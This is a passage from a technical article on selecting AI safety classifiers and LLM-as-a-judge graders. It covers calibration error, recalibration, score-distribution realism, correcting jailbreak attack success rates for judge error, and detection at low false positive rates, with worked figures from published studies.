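| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 11.8% |

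All six models were overconfident. Accuracy also hid opposite faults, since Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items while OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. A single expected calibration error (ECE) computed over all items hides such faults too. Llama's ECE was 3 percent on harmful items and 73 percent on harmless ones, because it was confident in its flags on both but they were correct only on the harmful half.

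OLMo shows why accuracy has to come first. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because its runs used mixed numerical precision, and OLMo had the lowest ECE and NLL of the remaining five models. A team selecting on calibration alone would have picked OLMo, which missed more than half of the harmful content. OLMo was 15 points less accurate than Gemma, so any sensible tolerance for accuracy differences would have excluded it.

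The dedicated classifiers were better calibrated on average. On datasets that didn't overlap with their training data, their ECE was about 13 percent, compared with 20.5 percent for the general-purpose models. Newer designs may do better. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 8.75 percent for their own classifier and 13.84 percent for the competing Qwen3Guard.

How a team measures a model's confidence can matter as much as which model it picks. OLMo's ECE falls from 12.7 to 4.0 percent when confidence is taken from what the model states instead of the probability it assigns to its answer. Stated confidence was better calibrated for all six of Hu's models and, on average, for Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' graders of student answers. But answer probabilities were better at identifying likely errors for all six of Hu's models. Candidates are comparable only if the team measures their confidence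 in the same way.

### Why select on something that can be repaired?

The last column of the table is a serious objection to using calibration as the secondary criterion. Hu produced those figures with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a single number T:

new log-odds = log( score / (1 − score) ) / T

A temperature T above 1 pulls all the scores towards 0.5. The chosen T is the value that minimizes the negative log-likelihood on labelled items. With T = 2.09, Grader A's 0.99 becomes 0.90 and its 0.01 becomes 0.10, the same scores Grader B gives. No temperature would make A's or B's scores match Grader C's, because the scores from A and B contain no information about which verdicts are doubtful.

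Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Temperature scaling changed no verdicts, but it reordered the models by ECE, moving Mistral from second-worst to best. Five of the six models ended up between 3.5 and 5.1 percent, and each model's results varied by 1 to 1.5 points between splits, so ECE gave little basis for choosing among those five. Ranking the models by their original ECE would have meant relying on a difference that fitting one number per model removes.

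Llama remained at 11.8 percent because temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5. A model that flags nearly everything needs its scores shifted as well as shrunk. Platt scaling does both by multiplying the log-odds by one fitted number and adding another.

A team with enough labels to measure calibration should also be able to fit a temperature, because estimating that single parameter takes fewer labels. With cross-validation, the team can use the same items for both, fitting on four fifths of the data, scoring the remaining fifth, and rotating. Liu and colleagues used only 100 labelled items from the same source as the test data, and Llama Guard's ECE on one set of prompts fell from 28.6 to 19.9 percent.

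The labels have to come from the kind of data the classifier will judge. When Liu and colleagues set the temperature on a different dataset, XSTest, the same ECE fell only to 26.0 percent. For MD-Judge, the best-calibrated classifier of responses, the XSTest temperature raised average ECE from 11.4 to 14.5 percent. Afrin and Shihab tested transfer more widely, with thirteen judges that rated the correctness of answers in eight domains, such as mathematics and summarization. Platt scaling with labels from another domain did harm in 34 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for temperature scaling with just 16 labels from the target domain. The judges were mostly small and each domain had 40 items, so these rates are rough, but the advantage of a few labels from the target domain is large.

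A stronger reply is that data change after deployment, and an earlier recalibration may not work on the new data. In experiments with image classifiers, *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures on some subtypes of each class and tested them on others. On one dataset, this left ECE at 1.4 percent for the familiar subtypes and 17.8 percent for the new ones, though the latter was still an improvement from 21.7 percent. A correction with more fitted parameters did better than temperature scaling on familiar subtypes but worse on new ones.

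How much a team can do about a change in the data depends on the kind of change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that act only on predictions they are confident in. When only the mix of classes changed, reweighting the old data raised precision from 75 to 94 percent, but the system then acted on fewer than half of the cases. When the correct labels for the same inputs changed, the old data did not help, and the team needed new labels. After 2,000 checks, monitoring had detected a small change of this kind only 11 percent of the time. Stable accuracy would not have been reassuring either, since Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in accuracy between two domains was only weakly related to whether a recalibration would transfer, with a correlation of 0.25 that could plausibly have been zero.

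Shift is a good reason to care about calibration in use, but it doesn't justify choosing the candidate with the best original ECE. None of these experiments shows that a classifier with good calibration before any correction keeps its calibration better on new data. It makes more sense to fit the same kind of correction to each candidate and then compare them on items from a later period, another product or a new type of attack. Original calibration should decide only if nobody will be able to fit a correction, as when a company releases a classifier to customers who will use its scores as they are.

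### Choosing by likelihood alone

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, give the clearest example of what goes wrong without an accuracy cut-off. They asked seven models that read both images and text to label inputs as safe or unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same instruction. Each wording is in effect a separate classifier. Across wordings, the unsafe probability of a typical input had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and dataset. A typical wording's confidence was 17.5 to 33.7 points higher than its accuracy.

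For each model, the researchers picked the prompt with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the 8,109 training items of UnsafeBench, a set of labelled images. For two of the seven models, the selected prompt ranked items worse than chance. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the selected prompt was wrong on 58.7 percent of the items, compared with 30.8 percent for the median prompt. With Gemma-3-12B, it was wrong on 51.5 percent, compared with 28.8 percent for the median prompt.

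Qwen's selected prompt had a lower NLL than the median prompt, despite making nearly twice as many errors, because NLL penalizes confident errors heavily. An error at 99 percent confidence adds 4.6 to the total, while one at 60 percent adds 0.9. Only 29 percent of the selected prompt's errors had confidence above 90 percent, compared with 71 percent of the median prompt's.

The published results for all 15 prompts show what the two-step rule would have done. The selected prompts were 31 and 25 points less accurate than the best ones, so any reasonable tolerance would have excluded them. With a tolerance of one point and NLL as the secondary criterion, the choices change completely:

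| Model | Rule | Errors | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | lowest NLL | 58.7% | 1.265 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | one-point tolerance, then NLL | 27.7% | 1.375 | 0.779 |
| Gemma-3-12B | lowest NLL | 51.5% | 1.758 | 0.366 |
| Gemma-3-12B | one-point tolerance, then NLL | 27.3% | 2.691 | 0.785 |

Weng and colleagues also compared prompts after recalibration. They combined every prompt with several corrections, including temperature and Platt scaling, and chose the combination with the lowest cross-validated NLL. For these two models, this selected the same prompts as the one-point rule. The corrected scores had NLLs of 0.526 and 0.521 on the test set. Before correction, Gemma's prompt had an NLL of 2.691, but nearly all of that came from overconfidence that recalibration could fix.

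ECE can even favor a score that doesn't distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones. Averaging the scores from all 15 prompts gave an ECE of 10.9 percent on UnsafeBench and 16.3 percent on a second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench. Assigning every input a score of 0.403, the share of unsafe items in the training data, gave an ECE of only 2.2 and 2.6 percent. The ECE of a constant score is the difference between that score and the benchmark's share of unsafe items, which was small on both benchmarks.

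The second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, also tested whether the corrections still worked on different data. On UnsafeBench, the best approach for every model was a single prompt with its own correction, which beat a corrected average of all 15 prompts. On HoliSafe-Bench, with nothing refitted, the corrected average had the lower NLL for six of the seven models. A team that compared the corrected candidates only on UnsafeBench would have chosen the one that did worse on HoliSafe-Bench for most of these models.

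Recalibration also did not keep the false positive rate within the intended limit. The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 5 percent of the safe training inputs. On new UnsafeBench items, the false positive rate averaged 5.1 percent for the single prompt and 6.0 percent for the average of prompts. On HoliSafe-Bench, the rates were 19.5 and 17.4 percent, more than three times the limit. Recalibration could not have helped the average of prompts, because it kept the scores in the same order and the threshold moved with them. A team with a strict limit on false alarms has to check the threshold on labelled items from the data it will screen, even if calibration looked good on other data.

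### Calibration error on small test sets

Even a perfectly calibrated grader has a positive ECE on a finite test set. Suppose a grader's scores for 300 items fall evenly into ten bins, 30 to a bin, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and suppose every score is exactly right as a probability. In the bin at 0.75, an average of 22.5 items will be harmful, but a real test set might have 20 or 25. ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error, so the gaps add up instead of cancelling. The average gap in a bin with true rate p and m items is about

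0.8 × √( p(1 − p) / m )

For a perfectly calibrated bin of 30 items with a true accuracy of 0.75, the expected gap between observed accuracy and confidence is 6.3 points. Averaged over the ten bins, the expected ECE is 5.8 percent, although the true calibration error is zero. With 3,000 items in total instead of 300, it would be 1.8 percent.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias can differ between models, so it can distort a comparison. A grader that gives only two scores, 0.1 and 0.9, puts 150 of the 300 items in each of two bins. If it is perfectly calibrated, its expected ECE is only about 2 percent. On a small test set, ECE therefore tends to be lower for a grader with two crude scores than for one with finely graded scores, even if both are perfectly calibrated. The bias is also largest for the best-calibrated candidates. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration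 Error Estimation* (2020) found that it grows as the true calibration error shrinks, and *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) found the same in simulations.

Some published differences rest on samples this small. Liu and colleagues compared ECE across responses from ten models, with between 33 and 69 responses per model. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2 to 37.3 percent across these groups. Some of that variation is probably real, but gaps of a few points between such small groups mean little.

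Debiased versions of ECE estimate the expected bias and subtract it. They are better for testing whether a grader is calibrated, because tests using ordinary ECE reject well-calibrated models too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). The corrected value can be slightly negative on a small sample. A grader that gives every item the same score also still counts as perfectly calibrated if that score matches the base rate.

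The Brier score is the better measure for choosing between near-tied graders on a few hundred items. It is a plain average over items, so it has no binning bias and allows the same paired comparison as accuracy. If Graders A and B kept the same pattern on 300 items, the 0.008 difference in their Brier scores would be 2.6 standard errors. Afrin and Shihab treat the Brier score and NLL as their main measures and ECE as secondary, partly so that a constant prediction can't look strong just by matching the base rate.

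NLL has the same statistical advantages, but a few very confident errors can dominate it. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, that single item adds 13.8 to the total, about as much as 15 errors at 60 percent confidence. On a small safety set, one or two wrong reference labels could therefore decide the comparison. By contrast, the Brier score for a single item can't exceed 1.

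The share of harmful items in the test set also affects the comparison. Weng and colleagues reweighted their data to simulate traffic with fewer unsafe inputs and compared the average of 15 prompts with the single prompt chosen by NLL. At the original rates of about 40 percent unsafe, the average had clearly lower ECE in 12 of 14 comparisons and clearly higher ECE in two. At 5 percent unsafe, it had clearly lower ECE in ten and clearly higher ECE in four. The NLL results hardly changed. A team should weight the test items to match the share of harmful content it expects in use before comparing candidates on any of these measures.

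## Realistic score distributions as the deciding criterion

A team can choose among graders of nearly equal accuracy by comparing their distributional realism, which is how closely the distribution of a grader's scores matches that of human ratings. Many graders give scores on a scale such as 1 to 5 with no probability attached, so the team can't test their calibration directly, but it can compare their scores with those that people give the same items. If qualified raters call 10 percent of a model's answers severely harmful and the grader puts 30 percent in that category, reports based on the grader will make the model look worse than the human ratings do.

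The term has no settled definition. Researchers write of "distributional fidelity", "distribution alignment" or "human alignment", and they measure different things under these names.

### What has to match

The simplest version pools all the items and compares how many times the raters and the grader gave each score. If the raters gave the top score to 30 responses, the grader should also give it to about 30, though not necessarily the same ones.

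A stricter version of this criterion requires a grader to reproduce how raters split on each item. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the human ratings of an item by the share of annotators who chose each label. If three of five raters call a response harmful, a realistic grader gives "harmful" a probability of 60 percent. The researchers trained language models to reproduce these shares, and these models matched the raters better and were more accurate than models trained only on the most common label.

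Matching each item takes many raters, because three raters who each have an even chance of calling a response harmful will still all agree a quarter of the time. Three experts labelled the jailbreak attempts in JailbreakBench, which is too few to reliably separate disputed items from clear ones.

People also call a test realistic when its inputs resemble real use. This kind of realism depends only on the data, so changing the mix of jailbreaks and harmless prompts could make the JailbreakBench test more realistic, but changing the grader could not.

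### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Suppose human raters and two graders score the same responses for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe):

| Score | Humans | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both graders give too few 1s. Grader X gives too many 2s instead, and Grader Y too many 4s.

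The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. With p for the human share of a score, q for the grader's share and m for their average:

JSD = ½ × sum of p log(p/m) + ½ × sum of q log(q/m)

For each grader, only two scores contribute to the divergence. At each of them, one distribution has a share of 30 percent and the other 20 percent, so the average is 25 percent. With natural logarithms, the result is 0.010 for both graders, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 0.693 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence treats scores as unordered labels, so it is the same whether the missing 1s became 2s or 4s.

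The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It is the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other:

W = sum over scores k of | share of human scores up to k − share of grader scores up to k |

Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice for a severity scale, because giving a harmless answer a 4 is a worse mistake than giving it a 2. Ten percent of Grader X's scores are one step too high, so its distance is 0.1. Ten percent of Grader Y's scores are three steps too high, so its distance is 0.3.

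Both measures are above zero for finite samples even when the underlying distributions are identical. For a scale with K scores, two independent samples of n ratings from the same distribution have an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of about (K − 1)/(4n), or 0.003 for five scores and 300 items. Some software libraries return the square root of the divergence instead, which would be 0.10 for the two graders above.

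### The yes-or-no case

With only two possible verdicts, the whole distribution comes down to the share of items that the judge flags. Among the three leading candidates for JailbreakBench, all of them flagged more than the 110 items (36.7 percent) that the reference labels call harmful:

| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Share flagged | Gap from 36.7% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-70B | 22 | 6 | 42.0% | +5.3 points |
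| Llama Guard 2 | 25 | 12 | 41.0% | +4.3 points |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 10 | 39.7% | +3.0 points |

GPT-4's scores have the most realistic spread, so by this criterion it would have been a better choice of judge than Llama-3-70B, which Chao and colleagues chose for its open weights.

GPT-4's advantage comes partly from its mistakes. A false alarm adds a flag and a miss removes one, so the two kinds of error cancel:

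gap in the flagged share = (false alarms − misses) / items

GPT-4 flagged seven fewer items than Llama-3-70B, partly because it missed four more harmful answers. Llama-3-70B could match the human share exactly by missing 16 more harmful answers, but this would lower its accuracy from 90.7 to 85.3 percent.

The difference between the two judges could also be due to chance. If they disagree on 31 items, the 2.3-point gap between their flagged shares is about 1.3 standard errors.

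### What the gap does to a reported rate

A benchmark that reports attack success rates passes the judge's errors on to its readers. On average, the reported rate is

reported rate = false positive rate + true rate × (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

With the error rates from the 300 test items, the two judges would report the following:

| True success rate | Llama-3-70B reports | GPT-4 reports |
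|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 19.9% | 18.1% |
| 36.7% | 42.0% | 39.7% |
| 60% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| 90% | 86.2% | 82.8% |

The distortion is worst for strong defences, where safety teams most want to see a difference. A defence that stops every attack would still appear to let through at least a tenth of them. Differences between attacks also shrink, so that a true gap of 20 points appears as 16.6 points with Llama-3-70B.

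A team that knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Epidemiologists use this correction for imperfect diagnostic tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the success rate measured with Llama-3-70B is 50 percent, the corrected rate is (0.500 − 0.116) / 0.830, or 46.3 percent. Even with an unlimited number of attack prompts, that figure would have a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, because the error rates come from only 300 labelled items.

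The correction weakens the case for choosing a judge by its flagged share, much as temperature scaling weakens the case for choosing by original calibration. Once a team has corrected the rates, their precision is what matters. The correction divides by a number that differs between judges, and a smaller denominator magnifies sampling error more. The denominator is 0.830 for Llama-3-70B and 0.809 for GPT-4, which slightly favours Llama-3-70B even though its spread is less realistic.

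All this assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new data as on the test set, which may not be true. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 10,389 attacks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over two to six turns. It also compares Llama Guard's verdicts with human labels for five target models. Llama Guard's false positive rate was 60 percent for answers from a small DeepSeek model, 18 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and zero for GPT-4.1 mini. Some of these rates are rough, since the published percentages imply only about 15 harmless answers from the DeepSeek model. Still, the differences are far too large for one correction to work for every model. With a false negative rate of 10 percent, a reported attack success rate of 80 percent would be corrected to 89 percent if the false positive rate were zero and to 67 percent if it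 were 60 percent.

Song and colleagues also measured success rates on the full benchmark with two newer judges:

| Target model | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.0% | 59.3% |

The judges differ by about 30 points on the first two models, and the choice of judge reverses the main conclusion. Qwen3-8B is the most vulnerable of the five models according to Qwen3Guard and the least vulnerable according to gpt-oss-safeguard. Agreement between judges also depends on the topic. Song and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard agreed with a GPT judge on 22 percent of the DeepSeek model's answers about unlicensed legal advice, but on 91 percent of its answers about financial crime.

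A team facing such a gap needs human labels for each target model, because the flagged shares alone aren't enough to tell which judge is right. Averaging over all five models would hide most of the problem, since the two judges' averages differ by only 15 points.

### Accurate graders that give too many As

The more accurate of two graders can produce the less realistic score distribution. Rainey and Roberts (2026), in *Leveraging BART to Assess CS1 C++ Programming Assignments using Rubric-based Criteria*, trained graders on 2,404 student programs, most of which the instructor had given an A. The graders were versions of two language models, BART and T5, and predicted both a letter grade and a score out of 100.

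Some versions learned from a single correct letter for each program. Others learned from softened labels, so that a program near the border between A and B counted partly as each. These are the main results, with the rubric included unless the table says otherwise:

| Grader | Accuracy | Average error in score | JSD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BART, single letters | 56.1% | 11.97 | 0.0071 |
| BART, single letters, no rubric | 53.4% | 13.18 | 0.0060 |
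| T5, softened near borders | 51.4% | 12.01 | 0.0022 |
| BART, softened near borders | 48.3% | 11.83 | 0.0023 |
| BART, softened everywhere | 45.7% | 11.29 | 0.0183 |

The most accurate graders gave too many As. When a grader can't tell programs apart, it maximizes its accuracy by always giving them the most common grade. Suppose 60 percent of those programs received an A and the rest a B. A grader that always answers A is right 60 percent of the time. If it instead reproduced the spread by answering A at random 60 percent of the time and B otherwise, it would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time.

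Checking whether a grader's score distribution is realistic can therefore reveal a fault that can't be seen from its accuracy. A grader that gives everyone an A would look accurate in this course, even though it never assesses the students' work.

However, the study doesn't show how realism works as a tie-breaker, because the graders weren't nearly tied. The two with the most realistic score distributions were 4.7 and 7.8 points less accurate than the leader. A three-point tolerance would leave only the two BART graders trained on single letters. Their divergences of 0.0071 and 0.0060 are too similar to decide between them, and the one with the slightly more realistic distribution was worse at predicting scores.

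The divergences for the two closest graders are also small enough that they could be due to chance. If the validation set held a fifth of the programs, about 480, two independent samples from the same grade distribution would differ by about 0.002, and these graders' divergences are no larger than that. Rainey and Roberts also trained the models with a term that pulled the predicted grades towards the overall grade distribution. A realistic spread was therefore partly a training target, which makes it weaker evidence of how well the graders had learned to judge programs.

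### The shuffled grader

The main weakness of the criterion is that a grader can meet it without assessing the items. If the human labels for the 300 JailbreakBench items were shuffled at random and used as a grader's verdicts, that grader would flag exactly 110 items, the same number as the human labels. Its score distribution would match the human one perfectly, and it would beat every real candidate on overall realism.

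This judge's verdicts don't help distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. On average it misses 63 percent of the harmful answers and flags 37 percent of the harmless ones, so it would flag the same share of answers whatever the true success rate. The correction for error rates can't be applied, because the two error rates add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. The judge's accuracy is 53.6 percent, while even the judge that matched strings of text reached 56.0 percent.

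Shuffling a grader's scores among the items never changes their overall spread, so a realistic spread doesn't guarantee that the grader is accurate. A team therefore has to apply the accuracy cut-off before it looks at the spread. Accuracy does limit how unrealistic the spread can be. Every wrong or missing flag is an error, so the flagged share can't differ from the true share by more than the error rate. For a judge with 90.7 percent accuracy, the difference is at most 9.3 percentage points.

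He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, built this comparison into a measure for judges of software tasks. Their "Human-Ceiling Agreement" is 0 for a scorer that draws scores at the humans' overall frequencies without looking at the item, which is in effect the shuffled grader. It is 1 for a judge that is as close to the individual human raters as they are to one another. Items on which the raters agree count for more:

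HCA = sum of w × (random scorer's distance − judge's distance) / sum of w × (random scorer's distance − humans' distance)

Here each distance is the average gap from the human scores on an item. The value of w is how much closer the human scores are to one another than the random scorer's are to them, or zero if they are no closer.

Some strong models did worse than the random scorer. In rating the conciseness of Java code summaries, Claude Opus 4.8 scored −0.32, Gemini 3.1 Pro −0.35 and GPT-5.5 −0.42. The same models scored 0.50 to 0.59 in rating whether the summaries covered the content. A judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient could get a negative result even if it ranked the summaries well, because the measure uses the distance between scores. The random scorer's scores at least fall in the right part of the scale. A realistic spread therefore has some value in such a case,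 although shifting the judge's scores might achieve the same.

Real judges can also come close to the shuffled grader's combination of a plausible spread and poor judgments. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, compared seven language models with human raters on text and images. (This Choi is a different researcher from the one cited earlier.) They didn't compare raw scores. Instead they used item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability from exam answers, to estimate a hidden quality for each response:

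P( score of at least k ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −a × (quality − b_k) ) )

The number a describes how sharply the scores separate good responses from bad ones, and b_k is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring k or higher. The researchers estimated the responses' quality once from the human scores and once from the judge's, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

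The distances ranged from 0.15 to 0.61, with no clear difference between text and images. They were 0.41 to 0.55 for the naturalness of dialogue, and 0.39 to 0.49 for the visual quality of images edited with a mask marking the part to change. But the correlation between human and judge scores on individual items was moderate for text, at 0.2 to 0.5, and close to zero for images. The image judges' scores had a similar spread to the humans' but seemed to measure something different.

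This version of the measure also does not detect a uniform shift in scores, because the model depends on the order of the scores and not on their values. A judge that scored every response exactly one point higher than the humans would have a distance of about zero, even though its average score would be one point too high. A team that publishes average scores should therefore compare the raw scores as well.

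Choi, Park and colleagues recommend checking a judge's consistency before comparing its judgments with people's. They made small changes to the judging prompt, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and measured how much the judge's behaviour varied. None of the image judges met their standard. That check would have excluded the worst cases here, but it can't replace an accuracy cut-off, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

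### When raters legitimately disagree

All these comparisons treat the human ratings as a fixed target, but for many items a careful rater could defend more than one answer. A comment may be toxic if read literally and harmless if read as a joke, and the instructions may not specify which reading to use.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the choice of a judge. Raters usually have to pick one answer (forced choice). Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable (a response set).

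The difference matters because forced choice discards information. Consider two comments, each rated by 100 people:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40 | 55 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 30 | 45 |
| Both are reasonable | 30 | 0 |
| Forced choice: "toxic" | 55 | 55 |
| Accept "toxic" as reasonable | 70 | 55 |

If the raters who accept both answers split evenly when they must choose, forced choice gives identical results for the two comments. But a platform that removes a comment when at least 60 percent of people find "toxic" a reasonable label would remove only Comment 1. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it is impossible to recover the underlying response sets from forced-choice ratings unless the instructions specify how raters should choose when they accept both answers.

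People and language models may also choose differently when they would accept either label. A person forced to pick one might usually choose "not toxic", while a model might usually choose "toxic". Their labels then differ even though both would accept either one. A worse judge whose forced choices happen to match people's will look better.

The researchers tested eight commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. In the toxicity task, which used comments from the Civil Comments dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But Mistral Small ranked first under response sets. Claude's decisions about which comments to allow were 30 percent less consistent with human decisions than Mistral's.

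That result depends on an assumption about the raters. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice ratings, so the researchers had to model the human response sets. They assumed a probability that a rater who had chosen the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for a range of values. They took the range from the language models, which they could ask for both forced choices and response sets. The probability was the same for every item within a task, which is unlikely to be true of real raters. The study shows that selection based on forced-choice ratings can go badly wrong, but the size of the loss in practice is uncertain.

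Comparing the spread of answers on each item helps only partly. Among the measures that need nothing but forced-choice ratings, the best was usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human shares to the judge's:

KL = sum of (human share) × log( human share / judge's share )

It did almost as well as the response-set measure until the assumed probability reached about 20 to 30 percent. Above that, it chose noticeably worse judges. Swapping the human and judge shares in the formula gave poorer selections.

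For a team choosing a safety grader, the easiest remedy is to write rating instructions that leave less doubt. Guerdan and colleagues suggest a "maybe" option that raters must use whenever both answers are reasonable. If a team already has forced-choice labels, it can collect both forced-choice ratings and response sets (all the answers a rater finds reasonable) for a small sample, then use them to estimate the missing response sets. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, a sample of 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with response sets for every item.

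A team also shouldn't prefer a grader because it seems to outperform people on items that raters disagreed about. Choosing items because certain raters disagree makes those raters look bad and anyone else look good by comparison. He and colleagues found that on disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to match the pooled human label better than the humans matched one another. But when they put a human rater in GPT-4-turbo's place and selected the disputed items using the remaining two raters, the human showed an even larger apparent lead.

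### Changing base rates and biased raters

A grader's flagged share may be realistic on one dataset but not on another. On the JailbreakBench items, 36.7 percent of which were harmful, GPT-4's flagged share was closer to the truth than Llama-3-70B's. With the same error rates, Llama-3-70B's would be closer once about 60 percent of the answers were harmful. At 90 percent, Llama-3-70B's share would be 3.8 points too low and GPT-4's 7.2 points too low. The order reverses because each judge's false alarms and misses cancel exactly at only one base rate, which is 68 percent for Llama-3-70B and 52 percent for GPT-4.

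On traffic where 1 percent of items are harmful, Llama-3-70B would flag 12.4 percent of items and GPT-4 10.8 percent, both well above the true rate. A team that plans to report rates should calculate the gap at the base rates it expects to see, rather than rely on the gap in the test set.

A team can't judge whether a grader's score distribution is realistic by comparing its scores in use with human ratings from an earlier test. If the share of severe scores falls from 10 to 5 percent after a model update, the grader may have become too lenient or the model may have become safer. The team needs human ratings of the new answers to tell which happened. A grader trained to reproduce an old distribution is especially risky, because it may keep giving about as many severe scores as before even when the model has improved.

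The criterion also favors graders that copy the raters' faults. If an instructor gives too many As, the grader with the most realistic score distribution will too. Accuracy measured against the same labels has the same problem, so using both criteria does not prevent it.

A team can work out how much label error would change its choice. In the JailbreakBench test, Llama-3-70B flagged 126 items and GPT-4 flagged 119, so Llama-3-70B would have the more realistic score distribution if at least 123 items were truly harmful. For that to be the case, the reference labels must have missed at least 13 more harmful items than they wrongly included. The experts disagreed about only around ten of the 200 responses they labelled, so that many errors, nearly all in one direction, seem unlikely. Label bias is therefore less of a concern here than sampling noise or a different base rate.

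## Error direction, ranking, cost and stability as deciding criteria

Other tie-breakers depend on the job. A filter that blocks users' requests needs a low false positive rate, while a judge that picks the best of several answers only needs to rank them correctly.

### Blocking content

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1 percent would block 10,000 of the harmless requests. At the 11.6 percent rate Llama-3-70B had on JailbreakBench, it would block about 116,000, though the real number would probably be lower because ordinary traffic contains fewer harmless prompts that look dangerous. A team running such a filter usually decides how many false alarms it can tolerate, sets each candidate's threshold to stay within that limit, and compares how many harmful requests each one catches.

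Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, made this comparison for four public safety classifiers, using 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones. Applied to the service above, with 10,000 false alarms a day for every classifier, the results are:

| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
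| WildGuard | 0.998 | 996 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 932 | 68 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 576 | 424 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 304 | 696 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 differ by only 0.004 in AUROC, but Llama Guard 3 misses 17 times as many harmful requests. Even with WildGuard, only 9 percent of blocked requests would be harmful.

AUROC hides these differences because it is the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent:

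AUROC = ∫ detection rate(f) df, for f from 0 to 1

AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, most of which no service would accept. False positive rates below 1 percent make up only a hundredth of that range. If one classifier caught everything in that hundredth, another caught nothing, and they were equal everywhere else, their AUROCs would differ by 0.01.

*PSA*, a forum post addressed to alignment researchers, borrows this argument from research on privacy attacks. An attack that reliably exposes one person in a thousand is dangerous even if it does no better than chance on everyone else, yet it can have the same AUROC as a nearly useless attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone. The post recommends reporting detection at false positive rates of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent.

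Accuracy can mislead in the same way. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and tested it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning made it more accurate overall, but at a 1 percent false positive rate, the share of harmful items it caught fell from 40.0 to 13.8 percent. As the model reasoned, its scores moved towards 0 or 1, including on items it got wrong. In one example, the probability it gave that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9 to 99 percent. When many harmless items score that high, a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most of the harmful ones.

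The same problem occurs with newer models. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares Iris, an open classifier from the researchers' company, Reflection, with seven other open models. On users' requests, Iris had an F1 of 88.8 percent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger reasoning model, had 88.5 percent. When each was allowed to flag 5 percent of the safe requests, Iris caught 78.6 percent of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6 percent. For the service above, Iris would catch 320 more harmful requests a day.

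Reflection ran this test on its own benchmark and against its own safety policy, which Iris had learned in training and most of the other models read in a prompt. The result may therefore overstate Iris's lead. Iris also didn't lead on every kind of harm. It caught 61.1 percent of requests about chemical weapons, while the best other model caught 65.6 percent, and that gap could matter more to some teams than the overall figure.

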